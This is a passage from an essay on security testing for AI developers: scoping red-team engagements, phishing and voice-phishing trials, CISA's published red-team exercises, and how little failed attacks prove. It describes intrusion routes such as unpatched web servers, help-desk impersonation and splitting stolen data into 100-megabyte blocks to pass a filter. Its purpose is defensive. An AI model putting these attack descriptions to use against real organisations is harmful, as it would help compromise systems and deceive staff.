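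The dispute weakened later tests. The Associated Press reported that the state's chief justice ordered lawyers to review every testing contract and administrators to consult sheriffs, both of which would have helped in September. His order also banned break-ins and any entry outside business hours, so the courts' testers could no longer test what a burglar could do at night. De Mercurio and Wynn say that Iowa later restricted such testing further. They now work for a company that sells such tests, but the chief justice's order alone supports much of their complaint.

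An AI developer that rents two floors of an office tower is in a similar position to the Iowa courts. It can authorise testers to enter its own rooms, but the landlord may control the lobby, the lifts and the loading bay, and employ the guards.

### Designs between narrow and open

Clients can widen a test's scope in stages instead of choosing between a test that is too cautious and one that is too risky. Since 2014, DOT&E has prescribed two phases of testing for military systems. Testers first work openly with the people who run the programme to find faults, then attack as an adversary would while the defenders try to keep their mission going. An AI developer could add a stage between these two, in which testers attack production systems while engineers stand by. It would begin each new stage only after dealing with any accidents from the previous one.

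The terms can also stay in force between tests. DOT&E found that writing separate ground rules for every event, network and red team had delayed tests. Two US military commands therefore approved standing ground rules that let red teams operate throughout the year. In fiscal 2015, a team working under these rules outside any scheduled test found an important vulnerability in networks that supported US Pacific Command. The team helped the network managers find a fix and then checked that it worked.

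A broad scope needs precise stopping conditions, because an instruction such as "stop if there is a problem" leaves the testers to decide what counts as a problem. In a test of a training cluster, the control team might order a halt if any machine drops out of the run, if a tester sees a customer's data, if someone finds traces of a real intruder, or if anyone calls the police. Each condition needs a named person who can order the halt at any hour. The testers also need to keep a list of every change they make so that the engineers can undo the changes.

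When the last step of an attack would do real damage, testers can stop just short of it. For example, a team that has gained the ability to alter training data can record proof of that access and leave the data alone. The company then learns that the attack route exists, but not how long its staff would take to notice corrupted data or how they would recover. DOT&E found the same limitation in military exercises. Its red teams were often in a position to disrupt missions, but officers seldom let them proceed, so there was little evidence of how bad the disruption would have been. DOT&E recommended carrying out those last steps on cyber ranges, which are separate networks built for practice. An AI developer could build a small range from spare machines and a discarded model.

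A concession can also replace a forbidden step. If the rules forbid calls to the help desk, the control team can give the red team the account that a successful call would have produced. The 0.40 in the worked example then remains a guess, because the exercise did not test whether such a call would succeed.

### Models in other companies' data centres

Many AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud providers, so their models' weights may be stored on machines they don't own. By fiscal 2021, the US Defense Department, a far larger customer than most, kept classified data in commercial clouds under contracts that did not let it independently assess the providers' own infrastructure. Nextgov's *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks* (2022) reported that the department's director of operational test and evaluation had told Congress this was "a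 severe limitation."

Some contractors offered to let military testers work alongside their own red teams. DOT&E called these joint assessments positive first steps but did not consider them equivalent to an independent test. Congress then told the department, in section 1553 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, to adopt a testing plan. The plan had to require future contracts for classified data to permit "independent, threat-realistic assessments" of the cloud infrastructure (quoted in GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*). An analyst warned that compliance could take a massive effort, according to Nextgov's *NDAA's cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says* (2023).

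Around the same time, Reilly (2023) reported in *National Security Agency plans to test out security of zero trust* that the NSA's red team would attack the clouds of providers chosen by the Pentagon. The attacks would test systems that verify every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The Pentagon had recently picked Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a large cloud contract. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 lists the Section 1553 plan as complete. A completed plan is weaker evidence than a completed attack, and neither gives an AI developer any rights of its own.

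Suppose the head of security in the hypothetical engagement keeps copies of her company's weights with three providers. She can authorise attacks on her company's own accounts, settings and code, as far as each provider's terms allow. She cannot authorise attacks on the providers' staff, buildings or management software, or on other customers who may share the same hardware. She could proceed in three stages:

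1. Her red team attacks the company's own accounts and software at all three providers. Each provider's terms settle whether it must hear about this beforehand.
2. One provider's red team joins hers for an attack on a few named machines that no other customer uses. Both companies put someone on the control team, and either can stop the test.
3. A provider's engineer gives her team control of one of those machines, as if an intruder had already beaten the provider's defences. The team tries to read a marker file that her company has encrypted there.

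The third stage does not establish how likely a breach of the provider is. To judge that, she depends on either the provider's test reports, which the provider has an interest in making reassuring, or a right to test that her lawyers negotiate when the contract comes up for renewal. A developer that spends heavily on computing may have enough bargaining power to get that right.

She also has to decide how many providers to include. If each of the three had a 0.10 chance of letting an attacker reach the weights, and the chances were independent, the attacker's chance of reaching them through at least one would be 1 − 0.90³, or 0.271. But her engineers probably install the same software at every provider, so one flaw in it could expose all three. A test at a single provider could find that shared flaw, but it would miss a flaw found only at one of the others.

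Tests should also cover the developer's smaller suppliers. If a data-labelling firm refuses to let anyone attack its network, the developer can give its testers the same access to the developer's systems that the firm has. Without touching the firm's computers, the testers can then find out how far a thief could get with that access.

### Stating what nobody tested

Readers who see "no critical findings" at the top of a test report tend to assume that the testers tried everything important. The report should therefore list the result and any exclusions for each attack route, and distinguish routes the testers tried without success from routes they did not try. For a restricted version of the hypothetical engagement, the report might include the following table.

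| Route | What happened | What the company may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed server | Two testers attacked it for 20 days and did not get in | It held against these testers for that long |
| Help desk | The head of personnel ruled out calls; the testers received an ordinary account instead | Nothing about the help desk; the account led them to the marker file |
| Contractor's laptop | The contractor's employer refused permission | Nothing |
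| Provider's management software | The provider's red team took part for five days | Some evidence, from a test that was not independent |
| All routes at night | The rules forbade it | Nothing about the night shift |

The middle column lists who imposed each limit. Without this information, a manager could keep a weak department out of scope year after year and no one would ask why. The column should also give the reason for each limit, because the remedy may be a new contract if the employer refused, or a longer test if the testers ran out of time.

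If the company combines the routes into a single estimate of risk, it can enter a range for any route that nobody tried, but it should not enter zero. If the figure for the server is 0.10 and there is no evidence about the other two routes, the formula gives a range from 0.10 to 1, which is all that a test of the server alone can establish.

Some results fall between success and failure, for example when testers find a flaw but run out of time to exploit it, or when the rules forbid them to. Gekker and colleagues want specifications to define how companies handle such cases. A report can list each one with the step where the testers stopped and why, so that the next team can start from there.

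## Testing staff with social engineering

In the worked example on scope, the attacker's best route into the company was a call to the help desk, and the 40 per cent chance that it would succeed was a guess. A company can replace that guess with evidence only if it lets its testers use social engineering, which means gaining access by deceiving or pressuring people.

### What each form of deception measures

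The cheapest social engineering test is mass phishing, in which testers send hundreds of employees the same false message, asking for a password or offering a file to open. In spear phishing, they write to a few chosen people, using details they have found about each one. Testers may also call the help desk, posing as an employee who has lost her phone and needs a new login. They may pose as a supplier or recruiter and correspond with an employee for weeks, or follow someone with a badge into the office.

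| Form | Who complied | Who reported | How fast defenders acted | What the access was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing | Staff who entered a password or ran a file | Staff who used the report button | Minutes until the message was gone from every mailbox | Whatever an ordinary account can open |
| Spear phishing | Whether any of the chosen few acted | Whether any of them raised the alarm, even after complying | Minutes until analysts locked the account | Whatever that person can open, such as a training cluster |
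| Help-desk call | Whether the desk reset the login, and which checks it skipped | Whether the desk told the security team about an odd call | Time until someone questioned the reset | The account that the caller asked for |
| False supplier or recruiter | What employees disclosed or opened | Whether anyone checked that the firm existed | Days until someone warned colleagues | How sensitive the information was |
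| Entry to a building | Who held a door or let a stranger pass | Who called security | Minutes until a guard came | The rooms and unlocked machines within reach |

Researchers who study telephone fraud can compare many calls. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, for instance, describes an experiment that varied one attribute of a scam at a time and called all the groups simultaneously. A company's help desk may have six people, so the percentage deceived would mean little. A test is more useful for showing whether the desk's procedure stops an impostor. If the desk resets a login for anyone who knows an employee's date of birth, the company can find that fault with one call.

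Testers can pose as recruiters to find out how much an engineer will say about her work, but they should avoid collecting real secrets. The control team can put an invented project name into her team's documents and see whether she mentions it in the interview. When testing a building's security, the testers need to agree when to show their letter of authorisation, because a tester who shows it at the first question won't learn whether a guard would have come.

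### Why the click rate misleads

Companies often summarise a phishing test by its click rate, the share of recipients who followed the link. But an attacker usually needs only one recipient to comply. If 200 people each have an independent 2 per cent chance of complying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

Suppose an attacker who steals a password will succeed unless a second login check stops them. The table compares what training and the login check could each achieve.

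| Situation | Chance that the attacker gets a usable login |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent comply, no second check | 98% |
| Training halves compliance to 1 per cent | 87% |
| 2 per cent comply, and the check stops each stolen password with probability 0.95 | 18% |
| 2 per cent comply, and the check has a 0.05 chance of failing for everyone at once | 5% |

Training alone would reduce the figure to 10 per cent only if no more than about one person in 1,900 complied. No trial described below came close to that rate.

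The formula also assumes that the 200 people act independently. In practice, one report lets the security team delete the message before others read it and reset the passwords of those who have already complied. Two companies with the same 2 per cent rate can therefore fare quite differently if one acts on the first report within ten minutes and the other leaves it until the afternoon. Testers should record when the first report arrived, when the security team acted on it, and what the red team managed to do in between.

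### What large workplace trials found

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a Swiss university study, describes a 15-month trial with 14,733 employees of a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails. Employees clicked on 5.7 per cent of the emails, but 32 per cent of the staff clicked at least once. About 25 per cent of the staff did something dangerous, such as submitting a password.

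Staff who used computers for varied office work reported 22 per cent of the simulated emails they received, while those who mainly used one specialised program reported 7.6 per cent. About 10 per cent of reports arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same message, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The five-minute estimate seems a little optimistic for eight reports, because if each has an independent 10 per cent chance of arriving that early, the chance of at least one is only 57 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for 25 reports.

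The reports created little work for IT staff because software sorted them first, leaving staff about one and a half emails a day to judge. Only 6 per cent of victims who took the dangerous action and saw no training page afterwards reported the email immediately.

The company also tried two common remedies. A short warning above the message cut clicks from 3,964 to 1,427 in groups of roughly equal size, although staff may have learned to associate the warning with tests. A voluntary training page, shown to people who had just fallen for a message, seemed to increase clicks. Employees assigned to the training clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the rest. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

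*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found a slightly better result for training. The trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, a far smaller difference than the subject of the email made.

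| Subject of the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

Click rates from different companies, or from different years at one company, are comparable only if the messages were equally hard to spot. A security manager who tested staff with the vacation email one year and the password email the next could report a large improvement even if staff had not become any better at spotting phishing.

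In the first month, 9.7 per cent of the hospital's staff clicked a phishing link. By the eighth, 56 per cent had done so at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven messages. The training had little chance to work, because more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed several static lessons did worse with each additional one. Ho and colleagues think this may help explain the Swiss result, because the Swiss company also used a static page.

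Their trial recorded clicks but not reports, so it doesn't show how quickly the hospital would have noticed a real campaign. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, counted both in a test of more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 16.8 per cent reported the message and 7.2 per cent clicked. None of these workforces closely resembles an AI developer's, and Lain and colleagues doubt whether their results apply to companies full of software engineers.

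### Messages written by AI

The people in those trials received messages that had gone to many others, but language models can now write a different message for each person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Software searched the web for each person's email address, and language models turned the results into a profile and then an email, for about three cents per email. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

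| Message | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personal, written by a human | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| General, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| General, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

(The paper gives the first rate as 10.0 per cent because it divides by the 3,310 emails sent.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but their personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the general emails went to people without any. In six groups of people who did have such information, an average of about 5.9 per cent clicked on the general emails, so personalisation somewhat less than doubled the rate. Each group had only about 100 members, so the true ratio could well be higher or lower.

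An attacker today could probably achieve more than the 10.4 per cent, because the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and the university had warned everyone a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. The human author's 24.2 per cent is also uncertain, because it comes from 99 emails by one expert.

Smaller experiments give conflicting results on how AI compares with people at writing phishing emails. Heiding and Park (2024), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, found that emails by GPT-4, a model from 2023, drew clicks from 30 to 44 per cent of recipients, against 69 to 79 per cent for emails people designed using rules of persuasion. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found no difference, with 54 per cent for both AI and human experts, but they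 divided only 101 participants among four groups. The Braunschweig trial gives developers a better guide to how employees behave at work. Whether AI has caught up with a skilled human writer will remain an open question until someone repeats such a trial with stronger models.

Personal detail in phishing emails may also make the staff who don't click less likely to report them. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers, who knew they were taking part in a survey. With each added level of personal detail, the odds that a worker said they would click rose by 28 per cent. Among those who would not have clicked, fewer said they would report the more personal emails and more said they would delete them. The Braunschweig trial could not check this, because the university had told staff to delete suspicious messages.

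The red team in the hypothetical engagement could write to five engineers instead of 200 employees. If each engineer has a 24 per cent chance of complying, the rate for the hand-written emails in Braunschweig, the chance that at least one complies is about 75 per cent. If each has a 22 per cent chance of reporting the email, the rate among the Swiss office workers, and 35 per cent of reports arrive within half an hour, the chance that the company receives a report in that time is about one in three. These estimates are rough because the rates come from different workforces. A company that relies on staff to report such emails should test them with a handful of targets as well as with hundreds.

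### Voices made by AI

Much of the evidence on voice phishing, or "vishing", comes from people who were not at work. An early automated system called ViKing telephoned 240 recruited participants and got sensitive information from 52 per cent of them, according to *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). The newest large study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 4,100 American adults. Each heard a recording or read a transcript of a fraudulent call and said whether they would do what the caller asked. Overall, 16.5 per cent said they would or might. The figure reached 36 per cent for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress, but it was much lower for callers who claimed to be from an email provider or a card company, whose calls are closer to what an employee might hear at work.

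Answering a survey question about a recording is different from handling a live call while other callers wait. The survey's findings about recognising AI voices are perhaps more useful for designing a test. According to the summary *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, listeners correctly identified AI voices 70 per cent of the time but recognised human voices as human only 24 to 46 per cent of the time. A help desk that judged callers by their voices would therefore turn away many real employees and still let some cloned voices through.

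Attackers already make such calls. Google Cloud, which sells security services, reports that they have cloned executives' voices from public recordings and used them to pressure help desks. Voice phishing made up 23 per cent of the cloud-related security incidents in its 2026 review. The heads of AI companies give many interviews, so their voices would be easy to copy.

A developer can test for this without cloning anyone's voice. The tester calls the help desk in their own voice, claims to be an executive and asks for a login reset. If the desk first calls the executive back on the number in the staff directory, the attempt fails, and so would a perfect imitation. A desk that resets the login because the caller sounded important would be at least as vulnerable to a cloned voice.

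### The attempt on OpenAI's staff

In May 2024, an outside source told OpenAI that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter was attacking some of its employees by email. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the document inside would have seen a list of error messages, while a hidden program would have given the attackers control of the computer.

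OpenAI found that its security controls had kept the emails out of corporate mailboxes. The group had also written to employees' personal accounts, which the company's filters do not cover. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls both sets of attempts unsuccessful, though the case study explains only how the corporate ones failed. The same group asked ChatGPT for variations of a job recruitment message. The message's intended recipients are unknown, but the request suggests that posing as a recruiter is a realistic scenario for a test.

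The OpenAI episode shows a limit of the workplace trials in San Diego and Braunschweig, where the organisers set the mail filters to let the simulated messages through. This concession skips a defence that, at OpenAI, spared staff from having to recognise the fake emails sent to corporate addresses. As with other concessions, a developer can delay this one, letting a copy through to staff only after the filter has blocked the original message.

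A company cannot authorise an attack on its employees' personal accounts. If an employee agrees, testers could instead open a harmless imitation of a malicious attachment on the laptop she uses for both work and private email, to see whether anyone notices.

### Whether a company may deceive its staff

Employees could reasonably complain that they never agreed to let their employer lie to them. The usual reply, which all three organisations with published trials relied on, is that staff know about the testing programme, even if they don't know when a message will come. This is closer to notice than to consent, because nobody could decline. At the university in Braunschweig, the staff council, an elected body that represents employees, also approved the exercise and the rule that nobody could opt out. Approval from a council that can refuse on everyone's behalf answers the complaint better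 than a line in the staff handbook.

Telling staff about social engineering tests can make them more careful, but a general notice once a year should distort the results less than a warning the week before a test.

The rules of engagement can ban pretexts about pay, redundancy, health, bereavement and family emergencies without weakening the test much. Someone who reads that she has lost her job, or that a colleague is seriously ill, feels real distress before she learns it was an exercise. Some testers would argue that tests should use such subjects because attackers do, and the San Diego results give them some support, because the most tempting email there concerned vacation. But the company gains little from these pretexts, because it already knows that somebody will comply if it approaches enough people, and it can grant the red team any account it needs as a concession.

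Less cruel pretexts can cause trouble too. The Swiss company cancelled a test email that posed as a request from the chief executive because it caused internal confusion. A tester posing as a recruiter may learn which employees want to leave, and testers should never pass that information on to a manager.

**Punishment.** Ho and colleagues note that in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up to the Swiss trial, emails warning of consequences for future failures helped as much as training. They take this as a sign that people mainly benefit from a reminder. Threats could also discourage someone who has just typed in her password from admitting it, and hers is the report the security team most needs. At the San Diego hospital, punishing everyone who clicked would have meant punishing more than half the staff. The hospital promised that the results would not affect anyone's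 employment. Confirming people's reports is a better incentive. In the Swiss trial, people who received confirmation that they had reported a malicious email went on to report more.

The researchers in all three trials worked with anonymous results, and the Swiss company did not record the passwords people typed. In Braunschweig, the researchers had to build profiles of thousands of employees from the web before writing to them. Data protection officers approved this, and the researchers kept the profiles on their own servers and promised to delete them afterwards. A red team that studies five engineers will learn much more about each one, so its rules should put their families and private lives off limits.

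Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a small test. If one of six people on the help desk reset the login, the other five will soon work out who it was. The testers can report that the desk reset it after two questions, and leave out the name, the date and the recording of the call. They can also blame the procedure, which the company can fix, for letting one employee decide alone.

Staff who feel tricked by a test may start to ignore genuine messages from the security team. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees spoke well of phishing exercises, but those employees had volunteered to be interviewed, and other studies found stress and fatigue. A debriefing can limit the loss of trust. The university in Braunschweig sent everyone a message a week after the last phishing email, while the Swiss company and the hospital revealed the test only to people who had seen a training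 page. In a red-team test, the debriefing has to wait until the attack is over, which may be months after an employee takes a deceptive call. Whoever approved the deception should then tell that employee privately, before the report reaches her manager.

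## Testing without social engineering, and how the results compare

A company that prefers not to deceive its employees can still have testers attack its systems. It can limit them to technical flaws they can reach from the internet, or run an assumed breach, a test in which the company gives them access at the start.

### Getting in from outside

In an external technical test, the testers start with what anyone on the internet can see. They list the company's public addresses, identify the software running at each one, and check the versions against lists of known vulnerabilities. They also look for default passwords, exposed administration pages and servers the company has forgotten. If they find a weakness they can exploit, they break in through it and continue as far as the rules of the test allow.

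The head of security in the hypothetical engagement could learn from such a test whether her engineers patch public servers promptly and whether her list of those servers is complete. She would learn nothing about the help desk or, if the testers failed to get in, about the inside of the network, where the weights are.

### Starting inside

For an assumed breach, the control team might give the testers an ordinary employee's laptop and account and ask them to reach the marker file. This separates two questions that a full attack runs together: whether an attacker can get in, and how far one would get afterwards. For a given way in,

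chance of reaching the weights = chance of getting in × chance of reaching them from there.

Suppose a red team has a 30 per cent chance of getting into a company's network and, once inside, a 90 per cent chance of reaching the model weights. It will do both in 27 per cent of tests. In 70 per cent of tests it never gets in, and the company may conclude that its weights are safe even though almost any intruder who did get in could take them. An assumed-breach test, which starts the team inside the network, would very probably expose the weak internal security at the first attempt.

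The split also helps the company decide where to spend money. Halving the probability of entry would reduce the overall figure to 0.135. Improving internal barriers enough to cut the second probability to 0.3 would reduce it to 0.09, and would also hinder a dishonest employee, who doesn't need to break in.

An attacker's chance of success after the initial breach depends on where they start. A contractor's account, a researcher's laptop and a public web server may give access to very different systems, so a company needs a separate assumed-breach test for each starting point it worries about. As with other concessions to testers, each test can measure detection only from its starting point onwards.

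### Three attacks by a US agency

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests other organisations' security by attacking them, and sometimes publishes a detailed account. In three of these tests, its team could use both technical faults and phishing, so the results give some idea of what each contributes to an attack. The attacks it describes do not include calls to a help desk or attempts to enter a building.

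CISA (2023) reports on a three-month test of a large critical infrastructure operator in 2022, done at the operator's request. In a July 2024 advisory, CISA describes SILENTSHIELD, an eight-month exercise at a large federal organisation whose defenders were not told in advance. The law allows CISA to test federal systems without the organisation's permission. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a third test, which lasted about three months at another infrastructure operator, again at the operator's request.

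| | First operator | Federal organisation | Second operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical attack from outside | Found no easy way in at more than three million addresses | Got in through an unpatched web server | Got in through a web shell, a small program that lets a visitor run commands on a server |
| Phishing | Two of seven recipients let the team in | One recipient let the team in | One of 13 recipients ran the files, but security software stopped them |
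| How far the team got | Across several sites, but into neither of its two target systems | The whole Windows network, then a machine at a partner organisation | Most of the Windows network and some of the target systems |
| Time unnoticed | The whole test | Five months, until CISA told the defenders | Unclear, because CISA reported the fault it had used |

At the first operator, the team eventually tried to get caught by staging 13 events that should have provoked a response, such as creating administrator accounts and sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data. Ten of them, including these two, drew no reported reaction, even though CISA considered the operator's security mature and praised it for running regular penetration tests.

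The red team did not go entirely unnoticed during its five months at the federal organisation. Security software quarantined several of its tools, but the defenders did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the security operations centre knowing. The red team could see them searching, so it reinstalled its software elsewhere. As in the hypothetical engagement, where an analyst closed a ticket, people noticed signs of the intrusion but the organisation failed to respond.

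The second operator's defenders did better, but only after a warning from CISA's team, which judged the fault in the web server serious enough to notify the operator officially. The defenders then began hunting for intruders and, over several weeks, cut the team's access until it held only four machines. At that point, the team and its contacts at the operator agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the attack and only report what they saw.

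Giving the warning was probably right, because anyone on the internet could have used the same flaw. During SILENTSHIELD, CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited a flaw that its own team had also used. The federal organisation took more than two weeks to install the patch after hearing about it. But after a warning, testers can't fairly measure how long the defenders would have taken on their own. Whatever the team reached at the second operator after the defenders stood down is closer to the result of an assumed breach. A control team can decide beforehand which faults the testers must report at once, then give separate results for the periods before and after a warning.

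The second operator's defenders also reacted to the staged theft. The team first tried to send out a gigabyte in one piece, but this failed, probably because a filter blocked it. The team then sent the data in 100-megabyte blocks, which got through. The defenders cut off the machine some hours later. An AI developer that restricts only the size of each transfer could lose its weights in the same way.

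### Which faults came from which route

The attacks from outside uncovered few faults, but they were serious. The federal organisation had left a web server unpatched for three months. The second operator was running outdated software, and its security staff had already warned management, which accepted the risk. The staff later set up a programme inviting outsiders to report faults. One participant broke in through the outdated software and probably left behind the web shell that gave CISA's team its way in. The operator had also put a filter in front of the server, but only in monitoring mode, so it blocked nothing.

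Phishing mainly revealed who would respond and whether anything would stop the attack afterwards. At the second operator, software the testers had not known about blocked the malicious files and raised an alert, but nobody read the alert.

Most of the other faults were inside the networks, and many would have been useful to an intruder who had arrived by either route:

- At the first operator, several ordinary accounts had administrator rights on important servers. At one site, nobody had changed the password of the account that signs every Windows login for more than ten years.
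- At the federal organisation, a former employee had left a file of readable passwords on a shared drive. Two of the accounts were powerful enough to take over most of the network, and their passwords were more than eight years old.
- At the second operator, a shared drive held the personal folders of hundreds of Linux users. With full control of one server, the team could read all of them, and it collected 61 private login keys and a readable password.

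An assumed-breach test would probably have found most of these without deceptive emails. An older advisory, also titled *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, describes a test in which one stage started inside the network. The team used weak passwords and badly configured systems to find several ways to take over the organisation's domain, the system that controls its Windows logins.

SILENTSHIELD shows how much a test's starting point matters. From the web server, the team took over every machine in the part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system for servers, but it had no credentials for the Windows part. It got into the Windows part only by phishing, which gave it a workstation from which it took control of the whole Windows network. A company that ran only one assumed-breach test, starting on the Solaris side, might have concluded that its internal barriers worked well.

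Either route alone would have given access to two of the three organisations. A test without phishing would have given the first operator a clean report on three million addresses, and a test using only phishing would have given the second a clean report despite the flaw in its web server. Three cases are too few to estimate how often testing only one route would miss a way in, and CISA chose which cases to publish.

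Larger collections of tests give less detail. CISA (2024) counted 143 assessments that it and the US Coast Guard carried out in fiscal 2023. The Record reports that valid accounts were the most common successful technique, at 41 per cent of successful attempts. Cybersecurity Dive gives 54 per cent for the previous year, when phishing links made up about a third. Valid accounts include default administrator accounts and former employees' accounts that nobody removed, which testers can often use without deceiving anyone. These percentages are shares of successful attempts, so they don't show how often each technique failed, which a company would need to know to compare the methods.

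The latest results from CBEST, the British testing scheme for financial firms, have a similar gap. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments, in which testers recorded 469 "successful tactics", or about 36 per test. It groups the weaknesses into five areas:

- unpatched or badly configured systems, and poorly encrypted data
- weak passwords and excessive access rights
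- poor detection of attacks and of data leaving
- weak separation between parts of the network
- staff habits, including help desks that barely checked who was calling

The Bank describes ten weaknesses in these areas. By a rough sorting, only two of them, staff who fall for social engineering and help desks that skip identity checks, require testers to deceive anyone. An assumed-breach test could find the other eight. But the Bank also says that attackers often get in through targeted phishing or a compromised supplier. It doesn't report how many of the 13 tests began each way, and even that number would partly reflect the scenarios the testers had agreed to follow.

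### How the methods compare

The table also includes the phishing trials and other deceptions already described. Its cost entries are judgements based on how many people and weeks each method needs.

| | External technical test | Assumed breach | Social engineering alone | Red team using every permitted route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | Unpatched, forgotten or badly configured public systems | Excessive access rights, exposed passwords, weak internal barriers, missing alarms | Weak identity checks, poor mail filters, slow reporting | Those along the path the team happens to take |
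| Realism | Good for attackers who only scan the internet | Good after the starting point; the entry is a concession | Good for the entry; often stops there | Highest |
| Repeatability | Good; software can repeat much of it | Good, if the start and target stay the same | Poor; staff remember, and messages vary in difficulty | Poor; each attack takes its own course |
| Cost | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low for mass phishing, higher for tailored approaches | High; often months of a skilled team's time |
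| Harm to staff | Little, unless it causes an outage | Little, though testers may see private messages | Distress and loss of trust | Any of these |
| What a failure to break in shows | These testers found no usable way in during the time they had | The internal barriers held from this starting point | These attempts did not work on these people | The defences together stopped one attack |

A full red team is the most realistic method but not the most thorough, because testers tend to take the easiest way in. But it is the only one of the four that tests how the company responds to a whole attack, from the first suspicious message to the theft.

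Changing the testers between tests can expose gaps in detection, but it makes the results harder to compare. At the federal organisation, the defenders were used to catching internal red teams with familiar habits, and CISA's team evaded nearly all their detection by using different techniques. The Bank of England wants firms to rotate their CBEST providers, partly for variety. But if the testers and their methods both change, the company can't tell whether a better result came from stronger defences or a weaker team. The head of security could repeat one assumed breach each year with the same starting account and target, for comparison, and hire new people for the full attack.

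There is no known controlled comparison of these methods at AI developers, though an unpublished one could exist. The evidence above comes from banks, infrastructure operators and public bodies, many of them with old Windows networks that a young AI company may not have. A developer could run a modest comparison by hiring two teams in the same months, one for an assumed breach and one for a full attack. If the first team found 30 faults and the second found 12, 10 of which the first had also found, the full attack would have added two faults and shown whether anyone noticed it.

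Until someone does this, the case for any ranking is fairly weak. If a developer could use only one method, an assumed-breach test seems the best choice, because it would have exposed most of the internal faults CISA found and does not involve lying to staff. It would not show the developer how its help desk responds to an attacker.

### What a failed attack shows

A company learns much less when a red team fails than when it gets in. Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds with the same unknown probability p each time, and n independent attempts all fail. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

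p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent attempts, all failed | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three failed attacks are still compatible with a success rate of 63 per cent, because at that rate three attacks would all fail about one time in 20. Few companies will ever commission 59 red-team tests, so most cannot show by counting failures alone that a break-in is unlikely.

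The attempts also have to be independent, and they seldom are. CISA's team sent phishing emails to 13 people at the second operator, and none of the emails gave it access. If these were 13 independent attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 21 per cent per email, and at that rate another 13 emails would have a 95 per cent chance of getting the team in at least once. But only one employee responded, and a product unfamiliar to the team stopped both of the files that employee ran. It would probably have stopped them for the other 12 people too, so the campaign is closer to a single attempt and rules out very little. An attacker who found out which product the operator used could have prepared for it, and CISA's team did find out once it was inside.

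Real attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, a red team that makes three attempts will fail at all of them 73 per cent of the time. An adversary who makes 20 attempts over a year has an 88 per cent chance of getting in at least once, unless the defenders learn from the early attempts. The upper limit on the success rate inferred from a red team's failures also does not apply to a more capable adversary.

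A defender of red teaming could fairly answer that the 95 per cent bound ignores everything else the company knows. Suppose the head of security initially thinks it equally likely that such attacks succeed 60 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. After one failed attack, the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50 to 31 per cent, and after three independent failed attacks it falls to 8 per cent. Three failed attacks should therefore reassure her about attackers who resemble her testers. But this conclusion depends on her starting assumptions, and she would need a reason for them besides the test.

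She can learn more from why an attack failed than from how many attacks failed. At the first operator, CISA's team failed to reach either of its two target systems. A request for a second login code stopped the team at one system. This is evidence that the control worked, although the test ended before the team could try to get round it. At the other system, the team had a plan it considered workable but ran out of time. The operator could have checked that plan by extending the test.

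## Testing what employees and contractors could do

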